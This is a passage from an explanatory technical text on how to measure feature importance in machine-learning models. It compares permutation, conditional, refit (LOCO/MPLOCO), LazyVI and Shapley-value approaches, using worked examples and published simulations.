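The training data contain no such inputs, so the model's output for them depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences on simulated data with ten features, each ranging from 0 to 1. The outcome was a linear function of the features plus a little noise, and the first five features each had a coefficient of 1. When the features were independent, the importance rankings were correct for a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings for the forest and the network placed that pair above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking for the linear regression was still correct.

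A smaller experiment shows what goes wrong in the forest. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but again has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. In a plot of x₁ against x₂, the 200 training cases lie along the diagonal and leave two corners almost empty. A decision tree predicts by averaging the training cases in the same rectangular cell, so a cell that covers an empty corner must extend to one end of the diagonal to include enough cases. Some trees therefore average cases with a similar x₁, and others average cases with a similar x₂. As a result, the forest's predictions depend on x₂ in the corners, where shuffling puts many cases. Neural networks have a different weakness. Across 100 networks the researchers trained on similar data, the outputs varied much more in the corners than along the diagonal.

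Hooker and Mentch call the resulting scores misleading, and they are misleading for someone who wants to learn about the outcome. But the score for x₂ correctly describes the forest, whose predictions do change when x₂ changes in those corners. An auditor should care about this if such inputs could occur, for example because a sensor fails and reports nonsense, but not if they are impossible, such as a pregnant male patient.

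The usual fix is conditional permutation, which draws the replacement value from cases with similar values of the other features. *xplainfi* (2026), the paper for a software package, treats the two kinds of shuffling as the ends of one scale. The analyst chooses which other features the replacement must stay consistent with. Choosing none gives ordinary permutation importance, choosing all gives the conditional kind, and choosing some gives a measure in between. In the correlated example, a replacement for X₁ drawn conditional on X₂ can vary only by the part that X₂ doesn't predict, which has a variance of 0.19, so the score is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. The table shows how the three quantities change for the model f = x₁.

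| Correlation of X₁ and X₂ | Population importance of X₁ | Permutation importance | Conditional permutation importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The conditional score is twice the population importance in every row. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that conditional permutation estimates the same quantity as dropping the feature and refitting, and so gives correlated features low scores. In the last row, the model returns x₁ and nothing else, yet x₁'s conditional score is 0 because every realistic replacement for x₁ equals the original. An auditor who relied on that score would overlook the thermometer, even though its failure would ruin every prediction.

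Conditional permutation also needs a way to generate realistic replacements. A simple one is to sort the cases into bins by their other features and shuffle within each bin. With many features, the bins have to be wide to hold enough cases, so the model has to extrapolate again. Hooker and Mentch, joined by Siyu Zhou, state in the title of a later version of their paper that "variable importance requires at least one more model".

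To build that extra model, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, convert each feature to follow a normal distribution and predict it from the other features. They then shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the result back to the original scale. If the converted features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones.

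They applied this to 506 records of house values in Boston, with three kinds of model. The biggest change was in a linear regression with pairwise interactions, which was also the most accurate of the three on test data. The permutation importance of a feature called ZN fell from about 220 with ordinary shuffling to 0.72 with restricted shuffling, moving it from first place to a minor role. Ordinary shuffling had raised the squared error by more than two and a half times the variance of house values, which was about 84. In the neural network, ordinary shuffling gave a feature called RAD a score about 300% higher than restricted shuffling did. The paper nevertheless rates the overall effect of extrapolation as low for the network and the random forest. In the network, the same four features ranked highest with both methods.

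A gap between the two scores is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks, because correlation between features can also produce one. For f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling gives a score 426% higher than conditional shuffling, even though this model equals the true relationship everywhere and so makes no extrapolation error. In a linear model, a correlation of 0.87 with another feature would produce the 300% gap. For ZN, the correlation would have to be 0.998 to explain the gap, so bad extrapolation is much more likely there. Borgonovo and colleagues found further evidence of it: ordinary shuffling of ZN gave the regression's predictions a long, heavy tail that restricted shuffling removed. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for extrapolation, which is a better guide than the size of the gap.

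### When zero doesn't mean unused

If f doesn't depend on a feature anywhere, all of these methods give the feature a score of zero, but a feature can also score zero when f does depend on it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish three conditions: the function doesn't depend on the feature anywhere, it doesn't depend on the feature near a particular input, and its gradient with respect to the feature is zero at that input. Each condition implies the next, but not the one before it.

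Integrated gradients can give a score of 0 to a feature the model uses, because positive and negative gradients can cancel along the path from the baseline to the input. Let f = x₁(1 − 2x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the path and averages 0. So x₁ gets a score of 0, and x₂ gets the whole change in the output, −1. Yet setting x₁ to 0 at this input would change the output from −1 to 0.

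The choice of baseline can also force a feature's score to be zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel has xⱼ − xⱼ′ = 0 and so scores zero. That includes the pixels in the empty middle of a handwritten 0, although filling them in might well change the network's prediction.

Plain gradients work worst on confident predictions. A classifier usually converts an unbounded internal score into a probability p. With two classes and the standard logistic function, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the internal score. This multiplier is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The network is then saturated, meaning that a small change to any pixel barely changes the probability. As a result, the saliency map is almost blank for the images that the network classifies most confidently.

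Raskutti and colleagues show this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used a small pretrained network and ten images of the digit 0, the five with the highest predicted probability of being a 0 and the five with the lowest. For the correctly classified images, the saliency maps were close to zero. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its distance from the baseline gave cleaner maps, but they were blank when the gradients were close to zero. Integrated gradients produced clear patterns even for the confident predictions, because the gradients were large partway along the path from the blank image to the digit.

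The comparison is small, with one network, one digit and ten steps along each path. The researchers also rescaled each map separately, so the pictures show which pixels stand out within a map but not which method gives larger scores. Still, the blank maps follow from the arithmetic of saturation, and it would be wrong to take them to mean that the network had ignored the image.

Averaging can also hide a model's use of a feature. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction over the dataset as one feature moves through its range. If f = x₁x₂ and x₂ averages 0, the plot for x₁ is flat, because the effect of x₁ when x₂ is positive cancels its effect when x₂ is negative. Permutation importance detects this use. If the outcome equals x₁x₂ and the features are independent with variance 1, shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error by 2.

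Permutation importance can miss a feature that the model uses, because it measures changes in error rather than in output. Suppose a badly trained model returns x₁, but the outcome is unrelated to X₁. The predictions are as useless after the shuffle as before, so the error stays the same and the score is 0, even though the model uses only x₁. A lending model could depend in this way on a prohibited attribute that has no bearing on repayment. The auditor can avoid the problem by recording the average squared change in the output instead of the rise in error, which gives 2 in the first example.

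### Three senses of "use"

"The model uses this feature" can mean that f depends on the feature mathematically, so that changing the feature alone changes the output for at least some inputs. It can also mean that the outputs vary with the feature in real data, whatever the cause, or that changing the real-world quantity that the feature measures would change the output.

These can easily differ. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income alone, schooling raises income, and people with high incomes buy expensive watches. The last row of the table adds a model that takes the readings of two perfect thermometers and subtracts one from the other.

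| Model and quantity | Does f depend on it? | Do outputs vary with it in real data? | Would changing it in the world change the output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f = income; years of schooling | No | Yes | Yes |
| f = income; price of the applicant's watch | No | Yes | No |
| f = x₁ − x₂; room temperature, as recorded in x₁ | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the output is always 0 because a warmer room raises both readings together. The output's dependence on the readings would show only if one thermometer were faulty or an analyst edited one column.

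Gradients, integrated gradients, ablation and ordinary shuffling measure the first kind of use, though they miss the cases just described. A correlation between the feature and the outputs measures the second. Measuring the third requires knowledge of causes in the world, which we can't get from the model or a table of observed data without further assumptions.

Raskutti and colleagues point out that fairness researchers have a separate criterion for each kind of use. Demographic parity requires outputs to be statistically independent of a protected attribute, which rules out the second kind. Counterfactual fairness requires that the output wouldn't change if the attribute did, which rules out the third. Raskutti and colleagues link individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions, to the gradient with respect to the attribute. A bank that deletes the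 attribute from its inputs removes the first kind of use but may leave the other two.

### Shuffling the oracle's inputs

So far f has been a trained model, but permutation importance does not require one. In their work on survival times, Wolock and colleagues also define it for the oracle predictor f₀, as the loss of predictiveness when f₀ receives values of a feature that are independent of the outcome and the other features. The population determines both f₀ and the distribution of the shuffled values, so the result is a population quantity. The same procedure measures model importance when f is a trained random forest, so the two kinds of importance can differ only in which function is examined.

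Two population quantities can still differ. In the correlated example, where the oracle is x₁, shuffling X₁ gives 2 and removing it gives 0.19. Under squared error, shuffling a feature gives exactly twice the value of removing it whenever the feature is independent of the others. (In the supplement by Wolock and colleagues, the two are equal in that case because the formula averages the oracle's predictions over the shuffled values before taking the squared error.) When features are exact copies of each other, the permutation importance, like the decorrelated importance, has no definite value.

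In practice, the analyst has to shuffle the inputs of a fitted model and hope that the model resembles the oracle even where data are scarce. Wolock and colleagues tested this in simulations with four features. The fourth had no effect on survival, so its true importance was zero under both definitions, but in some simulations it was correlated with the first. They generated 500 datasets at each sample size, from 500 to 3,000 cases, and counted how often each of two methods ranked the fourth feature last. One method compares the best predictions with and without a feature, and the other shuffles the inputs of a fitted random forest. With uncorrelated features, both methods ranked the fourth feature last more often as the samples grew. With a correlation of 0.9, comparing the best predictions improved in the same way, but shuffling got no better with more data.

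## Removing a feature and training again

In practice, one can compare predictions with and without a feature by training a model on all the features, removing that feature, training again in the same way, and comparing the two models' errors on new cases. The rise in error is the feature's refit importance. Statisticians also call it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, after a method in *Distribution-free predictive inference for regression* (Lei et al., 2018).

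Refit importance describes a learning procedure, meaning an algorithm together with its settings and the amount of training data. In the example of the two thermometers, suppose that training returned f = x₁. Without the first thermometer, the same procedure returns f = x₂, which is just as accurate, so the first thermometer's refit importance is 0. This doesn't help an auditor, because the model in use still depends entirely on the first thermometer. Refit importance doesn't describe the population either, since a different procedure might predict better from the remaining features.

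The drop in performance after retraining without a feature is the right measure for someone who will keep using the same training procedure. For example, a hospital that retrains the same kind of regression every year and wants to know whether to keep paying for a blood test should measure how much worse the regression does when retrained without that test.

Statisticians have classified LOCO as both intrinsic and extrinsic. Williamson and colleagues cited it in 2021 as an algorithm-independent measure, while Zhao and Williamson list it as extrinsic, and Brian Williamson co-wrote both papers. Population importance and refit importance are easy to confuse because the plug-in estimate of population importance is also a difference between the errors of two trained models, so every such estimate is the refit importance of some learner. They differ in their estimand, the quantity that the analyst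 wants to know. An analyst estimating refit importance wants the score of this learner, whereas one estimating population importance wants the score of the oracle and uses the learner as a stand-in.

### One collection of models for every feature

Retraining takes an extra round of training for each feature. In *Model-agnostic confidence intervals for feature importance* (2022), Gan, Zheng and Allen proposed a way to score all the features with a single collection of models. Zhao and Williamson call it MPLOCO, short for minipatch LOCO. A minipatch is a random piece of the dataset that contains only some of the cases and some of the features. The method has four steps:

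1. Draw a minipatch, train a model on it, and repeat this many times.
2. For each case, average the predictions of all the models whose minipatches did not contain that case. This is the full prediction.
3. Average again, but keep only the models whose minipatches also lacked feature s. This is the reduced prediction.
4. Subtract the loss of the full prediction from the loss of the reduced prediction. The average of these differences over the n cases is the importance of s, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error.

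Zhao and Williamson drew 500 minipatches in their main simulation, each with 80% of the cases and 80% of the features. A given case is missing from about 100 of the 500, and a given feature is missing from about 20 of those 100, so each reduced prediction averages about 20 models. Plain retraining would have needed only 61 models for the 60 features in that simulation. With thousands of features, minipatches require fewer models than plain retraining, because the same collection is used for every feature.

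The full prediction averages over all the models, including those trained without the feature. Suppose Y = X₁, where X₁ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the other features, and the learner is linear regression with plenty of data. The 80% of models that have X₁ return x₁, and the other 20% return about 0, the average outcome. The full prediction is then 0.8x₁, with an expected squared error of 0.04. The reduced prediction is 0, with an error of 1, so the score is 0.96, although the population importance is 1. If only 5 in 14 models had X₁, the score would fall to 0.59. An MPLOCO score therefore depends on the size of the minipatches as well as on the learner.

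To score groups of features, Zhao and Williamson sample whole groups into each minipatch. They count a model as lacking a group only if its minipatch contains none of the group's members. When groups overlap, this can give them oddly high scores. Zhao and Williamson compared MPLOCO with the split-sample estimate of population importance, which they call VIMP, on 500 simulated datasets with 2,000 cases, 800 features and 14 groups. All the predictive features belonged to groups 1, 2 and 3, and each pair of these groups shared some of them. Both methods gave these three groups confidence intervals entirely above zero in every dataset, but the groups' average scores were between 0.052 and 0.054 with VIMP and 0.0801 each with MPLOCO.

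The scores are identical because the groups overlap. Any minipatch that includes group 2 or group 3 also includes some members of group 1, so a model trained without group 1 is also trained without the other two. The score of 0.0801 is therefore the loss from removing all three groups together, and MPLOCO can't separate their effects.

### The gap between refit and population importance

For squared error, Zhao and Williamson give an exact formula for the difference between refit and population importance. Here R(f) is the expected squared error of f, f̂ is the model trained on all the features, and f̂ₛ is the model trained without s. As before, f₀ and f₀,ₛ are the oracles with and without s.

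The argument about plug-in estimates already showed that a fitted predictor's extra error is its squared distance from the oracle:

R(f̂) = R(f₀) + E[(f̂(X) − f₀(X))²].

The same holds without s. The residual Y − f₀,ₛ averages to zero at every value of the remaining features, and f̂ₛ and f₀,ₛ depend on nothing else, so the cross term vanishes again:

R(f̂ₛ) = R(f₀,ₛ) + E[(f̂ₛ(X) − f₀,ₛ(X))²].

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

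[R(f̂ₛ) − R(f̂)] − [R(f₀,ₛ) − R(f₀)] = E[(f̂ₛ(X) − f₀,ₛ(X))²] − E[(f̂(X) − f₀(X))²].

The left side is refit importance minus population importance, in units of squared error. The right side is the reduced learner's squared distance from its oracle minus the full learner's squared distance from its own oracle. The formula is exact and holds for any learner and any sample size.

Refit and population importance therefore agree when both learners are close to their oracles, and also when both are equally far from them. The table gives examples for linear regression with unlimited data. In the first two rows, X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables. In the last row, X₂ is standard normal and determines X₁ exactly, through a curve that a straight line cannot fit.

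| Outcome and removed feature | Full learner's squared distance | Reduced learner's squared distance | Population importance | Refit importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y = X₁ + X₂², remove X₁ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = X₁ + X₂², remove X₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Y = X₁ where X₁ = X₂² − 1, remove X₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For Y = X₁ + X₂², linear regression misses the squared term and explains only a third of the variance. It still gets the importance of X₁ exactly right, because it misses the same term whether or not X₁ is available. But it gives X₂ a score of 0, although X₂ accounts for the other two thirds of the variance. When X₁ = X₂² − 1, the full regression predicts perfectly but overstates the importance of X₁ by 2, the entire variance of the outcome. This happens because linear regression, unlike the oracle, can't recover X₁ from X₂.

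So the full model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its refit scores match the population. An analyst can't compute the two distances either, because the oracles are unknown. A partial remedy is to try several learners on each set of features and subtract the lowest error with the feature from the lowest error without it, even if the two errors come from different learners. In the last row of the table, a learner that can fit curves would have the lowest error once X₁ was removed, and the false importance would disappear.

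By the same formula, refit importance, unlike population importance, can be negative if the full learner is further from its oracle than the reduced one. In the simulation with 14 groups, MPLOCO gave the 11 groups of pure noise average scores between −0.0050 and −0.0024. This is probably partly because each minipatch held five groups, so a minipatch without a given noise group was more likely to include the groups with predictive features.

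### When the gap closes

Zhao and Williamson prove that under four conditions the gap vanishes in large samples:

- Both learners approach their oracles faster than n^(−1/4).
- The difference in loss between the two learners, case by case, approaches the difference between the two oracles. This follows from the condition on the learners if outcomes and predictions are bounded.
- MPLOCO and VIMP each give estimates with an approximately normal distribution around their own targets. For MPLOCO, this requires enough minipatches, limits on their size, and predictions that don't vary too much from one minipatch to another.
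- The difference in loss between the two oracles varies from case to case.

If all four hold, the gap shrinks faster than 1/√n, so it is negligible next to the sampling error. MPLOCO and VIMP then have the same normal distribution in large samples, centred on the population importance, so an analyst can read an MPLOCO interval as an interval for either quantity.

The speed requirement is the same as for plug-in estimates. It is stricter than the gap formula needs, because two large distances can cancel. For losses other than squared error, Zhao and Williamson directly assume that the difference between the two learners' excess errors shrinks fast enough, which allows such cancellation.

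The theorem's condition on variation rules out features with zero importance, for which the standard interval for plug-in estimates also fails. The theorem also requires the ensemble to approach the full oracle, which a minipatch ensemble with a fixed share of the features generally can't do. In the example where Y = X₁, the full prediction stays at 0.8x₁ however large the sample grows. The theorem would apply to such an ensemble only if the share of features in each minipatch rose towards 100%.

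### How much the learner matters

To see how large the gap can be with 1,000 cases, Zhao and Williamson simulated 200 datasets with 60 independent standard normal features and a yes-or-no outcome that depended only on X₁ and X₂. The paper gives the probability of a "yes" as exp(2x₁ − 2x₂), which can't be right because it exceeds 1 whenever x₁ is larger than x₂. They must have used the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−(2x₁ − 2x₂))). With that function, the population importance of X₁ is about 0.071, which matches their figure of 0.0710. The variance of the outcome is 0.25, so losing X₁ lowers the oracle's R² by 0.28.

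They applied MPLOCO with five learners: a linear model, three random forests, and logistic regression, which has the correct form here. The strong forest had 200 trees with a minimum node size of 20 cases, and the weak one had 50 trees with a minimum of 300, so its trees could make very few splits. For VIMP they used logistic regression, a linear model and a default forest. As a reference value for each learner, they approximated its own refit importance from a large simulated test set, but for VIMP's forest they reused the strong forest's value. The last two columns of the table give the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained each target.

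| Method and learner | Reference value | Mean estimate | Intervals containing 0.0710 | Intervals containing the reference value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPLOCO, logistic regression | 0.0708 | 0.0692 | 92% | 91.5% |
| MPLOCO, linear model | 0.0571 | 0.0588 | 58.5% | 86.5% |
| MPLOCO, strong forest | 0.0690 | 0.0540 | 8% | 11% |
| MPLOCO, middle forest | 0.0672 | 0.0496 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| MPLOCO, weak forest | 0.0612 | 0.0363 | 0% | 0% |
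| VIMP, logistic regression | 0.0708 | 0.0720 | 88% | 87.5% |
| VIMP, linear model | 0.0571 | 0.0619 | 90% | 91% |
| VIMP, forest | 0.0690 | 0.0592 | 57.5% | 68.5% |

With logistic regression, the two targets almost coincide, and both methods come close to them. The linear model's reference value is 0.0139 lower, which the gap formula explains. With both features, the true probability follows a steep S-shaped curve, and the best straight line has a squared distance of about 0.015 from it. Without X₁, the best available prediction is a gentler curve in x₂, and the squared distance is only about 0.001. The full learner is therefore much further from its oracle than the reduced one, so the score is too low.

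The forests do worse. A learner that always predicted the average outcome would give every feature a refit importance of 0, and the weak forest's mean estimate of 0.0363 is about halfway between the population value and 0. None of its 200 intervals contained the population value. The forests' estimates were also well below their own reference values, but this comparison is rough because each learner has a single reference value, while the theoretical target changes with every dataset.

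VIMP's estimates also depend on the learner. They averaged 0.0720 with logistic regression, 0.0619 with the linear model and 0.0592 with the forest, although all three are meant to estimate the same population quantity. VIMP's good coverage with the linear model is mostly due to wide intervals. Its average standard error there was 0.024, three times that of MPLOCO with the same learner, so its intervals usually included the true value even though their centres were too low. The word "intrinsic" describes what the analyst wants to estimate, and a poor learner will still estimate it poorly.

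### Two methods on the same HIV data

The data on 611 laboratory-made viruses and the antibody VRC01 allow a comparison on a real problem. A virus counts as sensitive if its IC50, the antibody concentration that neutralises half of the virus in the laboratory, is below 1.

In their 2021 analysis, Williamson and colleagues asked how much each of 13 groups of features adds to the geographic region that a virus came from. They used the Super Learner, with both accuracy and AUC as scores. Five groups stood out:

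- the sites where the virus attaches to CD4, a protein on human immune cells
- the antibody's footprint, the positions that VRC01 itself binds to
- sites with enough exposed surface area
- sites that vary together with the footprint
- sites for glycosylation, the attachment of sugar molecules

On the AUC scale, their p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, all below the threshold of 0.0038, which was corrected for 13 tests. Accuracy and AUC gave nearly the same ranking but different scores and p-values.

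This is close to a marginal measure because it considers each group alongside geography only. The sites that vary together with the footprint can score well because they carry the same information, whether or not they affect the antibody themselves.

Zhao and Williamson used the same viruses, with about 800 features in 14 groups, but this time they removed each group from the full set. Both MPLOCO and VIMP used logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and measured importance by squared error. MPLOCO trained on 2,000 minipatches, each with 95% of the viruses and five of the 14 groups.

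Both methods ranked the antibody's footprint, the CD4 binding sites and the exposed surface sites among the most important groups. Biologists would expect the footprint and the CD4 sites to matter, and the exposed sites plausibly matter because the antibody has to reach its target. Both methods gave low scores to the overall geometry of the virus, its number of cysteines (cysteine is an amino acid), measures of the bulk of its amino acids, and geography.

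Only MPLOCO gave a relatively large score to a group of glycosylation sites with a specific link to VRC01. One possible reason is that the lasso models used these sites as a substitute for information in other groups. Another is that the groups overlap, which in the simulation made MPLOCO score several groups as one.

The methods' results differed more for single features. Within the footprint, Zhao and Williamson picked the top 20 features separately for each method. The lists overlapped only partly. Both included positions 463, 465 and 466 of the protein, in the same or a closely related form. MPLOCO gave many features small positive scores with narrow intervals, while VIMP's intervals were wider and often included zero, as expected for correlated positions. Data from 611 viruses can't show which of several overlapping positions matters. MPLOCO's narrow intervals are not evidence that it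 has identified the right one, since its intervals for forests in the simulation were also narrow and almost always missed the true value.

### Approximating retraining in a neural network

Removing each of p features in turn and retraining takes p + 1 rounds of training, including one for the full model. This is manageable for a regression but can be prohibitive for a large neural network. A common shortcut is to set the feature to its average and run the original network again. This is ablation with the average as the baseline, though the papers on this subject call it dropout. Because the network stays fixed, this method doesn't show how well it could predict from the remaining features after retraining.

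In *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) proposed LazyVI, a method between the two. It relies on what researchers call the lazy regime, in which the weights of a very wide network barely move during training, so the output is almost a linear function of the change in weights. If the trained network h has weights θ, a small change ω to them alters the output by approximately ω · ∇h(x). The gradient here is with respect to the weights, whereas a saliency map uses the gradient with respect to the input.

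To score feature j, LazyVI sets it to its average in every training case and records the trained network's errors eᵢ on these altered cases x̃ᵢ. It then looks for the change in weights that best corrects them, by minimising

(1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ω · ∇h(x̃ᵢ))² + λ‖ω‖².

This is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients, and a computer can solve it directly without further training. Adding the solution to the weights gives an approximate reduced network. The feature's importance is the difference in error between the reduced and full networks on held-out cases.

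Gao and colleagues prove that the importance estimate has an error of order 1/√n if the network is wide enough (of order √n), the penalty is large enough, and the gradients can represent the correction the network needs. In their experiments, the scores were much less accurate when they linearised around random weights instead of the trained ones.

They tested LazyVI on the probit model that Williamson and colleagues had used, with 100 datasets of 1,000 cases. LazyVI and full retraining both had little bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average, including the choice of penalty, and retraining took 7.5. They also used ten ocean temperature indices to predict winter precipitation in the southwestern United States. Several of the indices for the El Niño region are nearly copies of one another. For two of these, setting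 the index to its average gave a much higher importance than retraining did, and LazyVI came much closer to the retraining result. They then removed growing shares of 220 ocean locations, following a benchmark that uses retraining to grade attribution methods. LazyVI's speed advantage was smaller in this test, at 1.8 seconds against 3.2 for retraining.

Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, extend LazyVI to yes-or-no outcomes by replacing the ridge regression with a penalised logistic regression. The 2022 proof shows that the reduced network's error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/4), but valid confidence intervals require a strictly faster rate, which the new paper proves. Its proof assumes that the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares the gradients of every pair of cases, fall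 off quickly, and that the number of weights grows more slowly than √n / log n.

The limit on the number of weights is hard to reconcile with practice. For 5,000 cases, √n / log n is about 8, and the network in their simulations had roughly 3,000 weights. The limit is a condition on growth rates, so it doesn't rule out any particular network, but it gives little assurance about this one. The test for zero importance also has a problem, because the variance in the theorem is zero when the importance is zero. This led Williamson and colleagues to split the sample.

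The simulated results are better than the theory suggests. With ten features and 5,000 cases, the test falsely called the one irrelevant feature important in 5.9% of runs when the other nine had linear effects and in 4.7% when their effects were nonlinear, both close to the intended 5%. In the nonlinear case, it detected each of the nine relevant features at least 96% of the time. Logistic regression detected three of them less than 5% of the time because those three affected the outcome through a square or an absolute value, which a linear term can't pick up.

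Singh and colleagues then trained a network to tell the digit 8 from 9 in about 11,800 MNIST images, and removed whole regions of the images. The table gives the importance of two regions as a multiple of the value from retraining.

| Region | Retraining | LazyVI, relative to retraining | Setting pixels to their average, relative to retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom half of the image | 0.075 | 1.72 | 14 |
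| Small square where the lower loop of the 8 closes | 0.029 | 1.07 | 4.1 |

LazyVI is far closer to retraining than the shortcut, though its 72% error is still large. The results for the top half are unusable because the paper gives two incompatible scores, 0.0338 and 0.0046, and calls only the larger one significant.

The final LazyVI fit reportedly took between 4.2 and 4.8 seconds per region, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining. But the LazyVI times leave out the 30 preliminary fits used to choose the penalty, which took up most of the time. If each of those took even a third as long as the final fit, LazyVI was slower than retraining for nearly every region.

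The choice of method can change which features appear most important. In an analysis of Alzheimer's disease, Singh and colleagues tested 15,837 genes in 521 people, and the ten most significant genes from LazyVI had none in common with the ten from logistic regression. They cite earlier research linking genes from each list to the disease. With so many tests and so few people, though, chance alone could produce two lists with no overlap.

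LazyVI becomes impractical for very large datasets because the neural tangent kernel is a matrix with a row and a column for every case. For the 500,000 participants of the UK Biobank, a British health database, the matrix would have 250 billion entries and take up about two terabytes at standard precision. The theory in the 2026 paper also covers only fully connected networks, not the convolutional networks common in image analysis or the transformers behind language models.

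*Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (Sun and Raskutti, 2024) avoids the matrix. It sets the feature to its average and continues ordinary training from the trained network's weights for a few steps. For gradient-boosted trees, which add one small tree at a time to correct the errors so far, the method keeps the existing trees and adds a few more.

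The number of training steps determines what the score measures. Suppose again that Y = X₁ + noise, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and the trained model is f = x₁. If X₁ is removed and the model isn't trained further, it returns 0 and X₁ scores 1, as in ablation. As training continues, the weight on X₂ rises from 0 towards 0.9 and the score falls towards the population importance, 0.19. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.9, the score is 0.47 after 5 steps, 0.29 after 10 and 0.20 after 20. Stopping early therefore leaves the score between model importance and refit importance. The ridge penalty in LazyVI has the same effect because it keeps the weights near their starting values, which may be why LazyVI overstated the importance of the bottom half of the digits.

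Training for too long also does harm, because the network starts to fit the noise in its training cases. Sun and Raskutti derive a best stopping time and prove that the reduced model's squared error is then of order n^(−1/2) or smaller, if the network is wide enough. Their formula for this time depends on the amount of noise in the outcome and the distance between the trained model and the reduced oracle, but an analyst working with real data knows neither.

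## Shapley values: one formula for several quantities

With two identical thermometers, removing one leaves the R² at 1, while adding one to an empty set of features raises it from 0 to 1. The Shapley value averages the change in R² over both cases and, when there are more features, over the cases in between. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. It is now one of the most popular ways to explain a model's predictions, but the formula gives quite different quantities depending on what one puts into it.

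### The formula and its missing ingredient

The formula needs a value function v, which gives a number v(S) for every set S of players. Here the players are features. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much v changes when feature j joins. The Shapley value of j is the average change over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

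The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j, and p is the number of features. Two features have only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the features' values add up to v(all features) − v(∅), features that always contribute equally get equal values, a feature that never contributes gets zero, and if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under those functions.

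Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this uniqueness means little for machine learning, because a model doesn't come with a value function. A model needs all p inputs to produce an output, so the analyst has to decide what the output is when only some of them are known. One option is to set the unknown features to a baseline, which they call Baseline Shapley. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), v is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each feature gets 0.5. For the same case, ablation gave 1 and 1, and integrated gradients gave 1 and 0.

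The other common options average over the unknown features but differ in which distribution they use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

Let f = x₁, where X₁ and X₂ are normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. For a particular case (x₁, x₂), v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values and the other features vary. In the interventional form, the other features follow their distribution in the whole population. In the observational (or conditional) form, they follow their distribution among cases with the same values of the features in S.

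| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Observational v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| X₂ | 0 | r·x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The forms differ only when X₂ alone is known. Knowing x₂ helps to predict x₁, and therefore the output, in the observational form but not in the interventional form. Putting the table into the formula gives interventional Shapley values of x₁ for X₁ and 0 for X₂. The observational values are x₁ − r·x₂/2 for X₁ and r·x₂/2 for X₂. With r = 0.9 and both features equal to 1, the observational values are 0.55 and 0.45, so X₂ gets nearly half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is exactly average, yet the observational values are −0.45 and 0.45.

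Suppose that both thermometers read x and that the model f returns w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂. The interventional values are wx and (1 − w)x, which measure how much the model relies on each thermometer. The observational values are both x/2, whatever w is, because they depend only on what f returns for inputs that occur in the population, and for those inputs f returns x for every w. The interventional values also depend on what f returns for inputs that never occur.

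### The dispute over the two forms

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, in 2017. They defined it with the observational form but approximated that form by assuming independent features, which gives the interventional form. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional form should have been the definition. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Changing one of those numbers doesn't change the others, even if the real features influence each other. To measure an input's effect on the output, one should therefore let the other inputs vary as they normally do, whatever the value of that input, which is what the interventional form does.

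Janzing and colleagues also tested both forms on linear models, and the interventional values came closer to the true contributions. But they defined the true contribution of feature j as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments illustrate their position without adding support to it.

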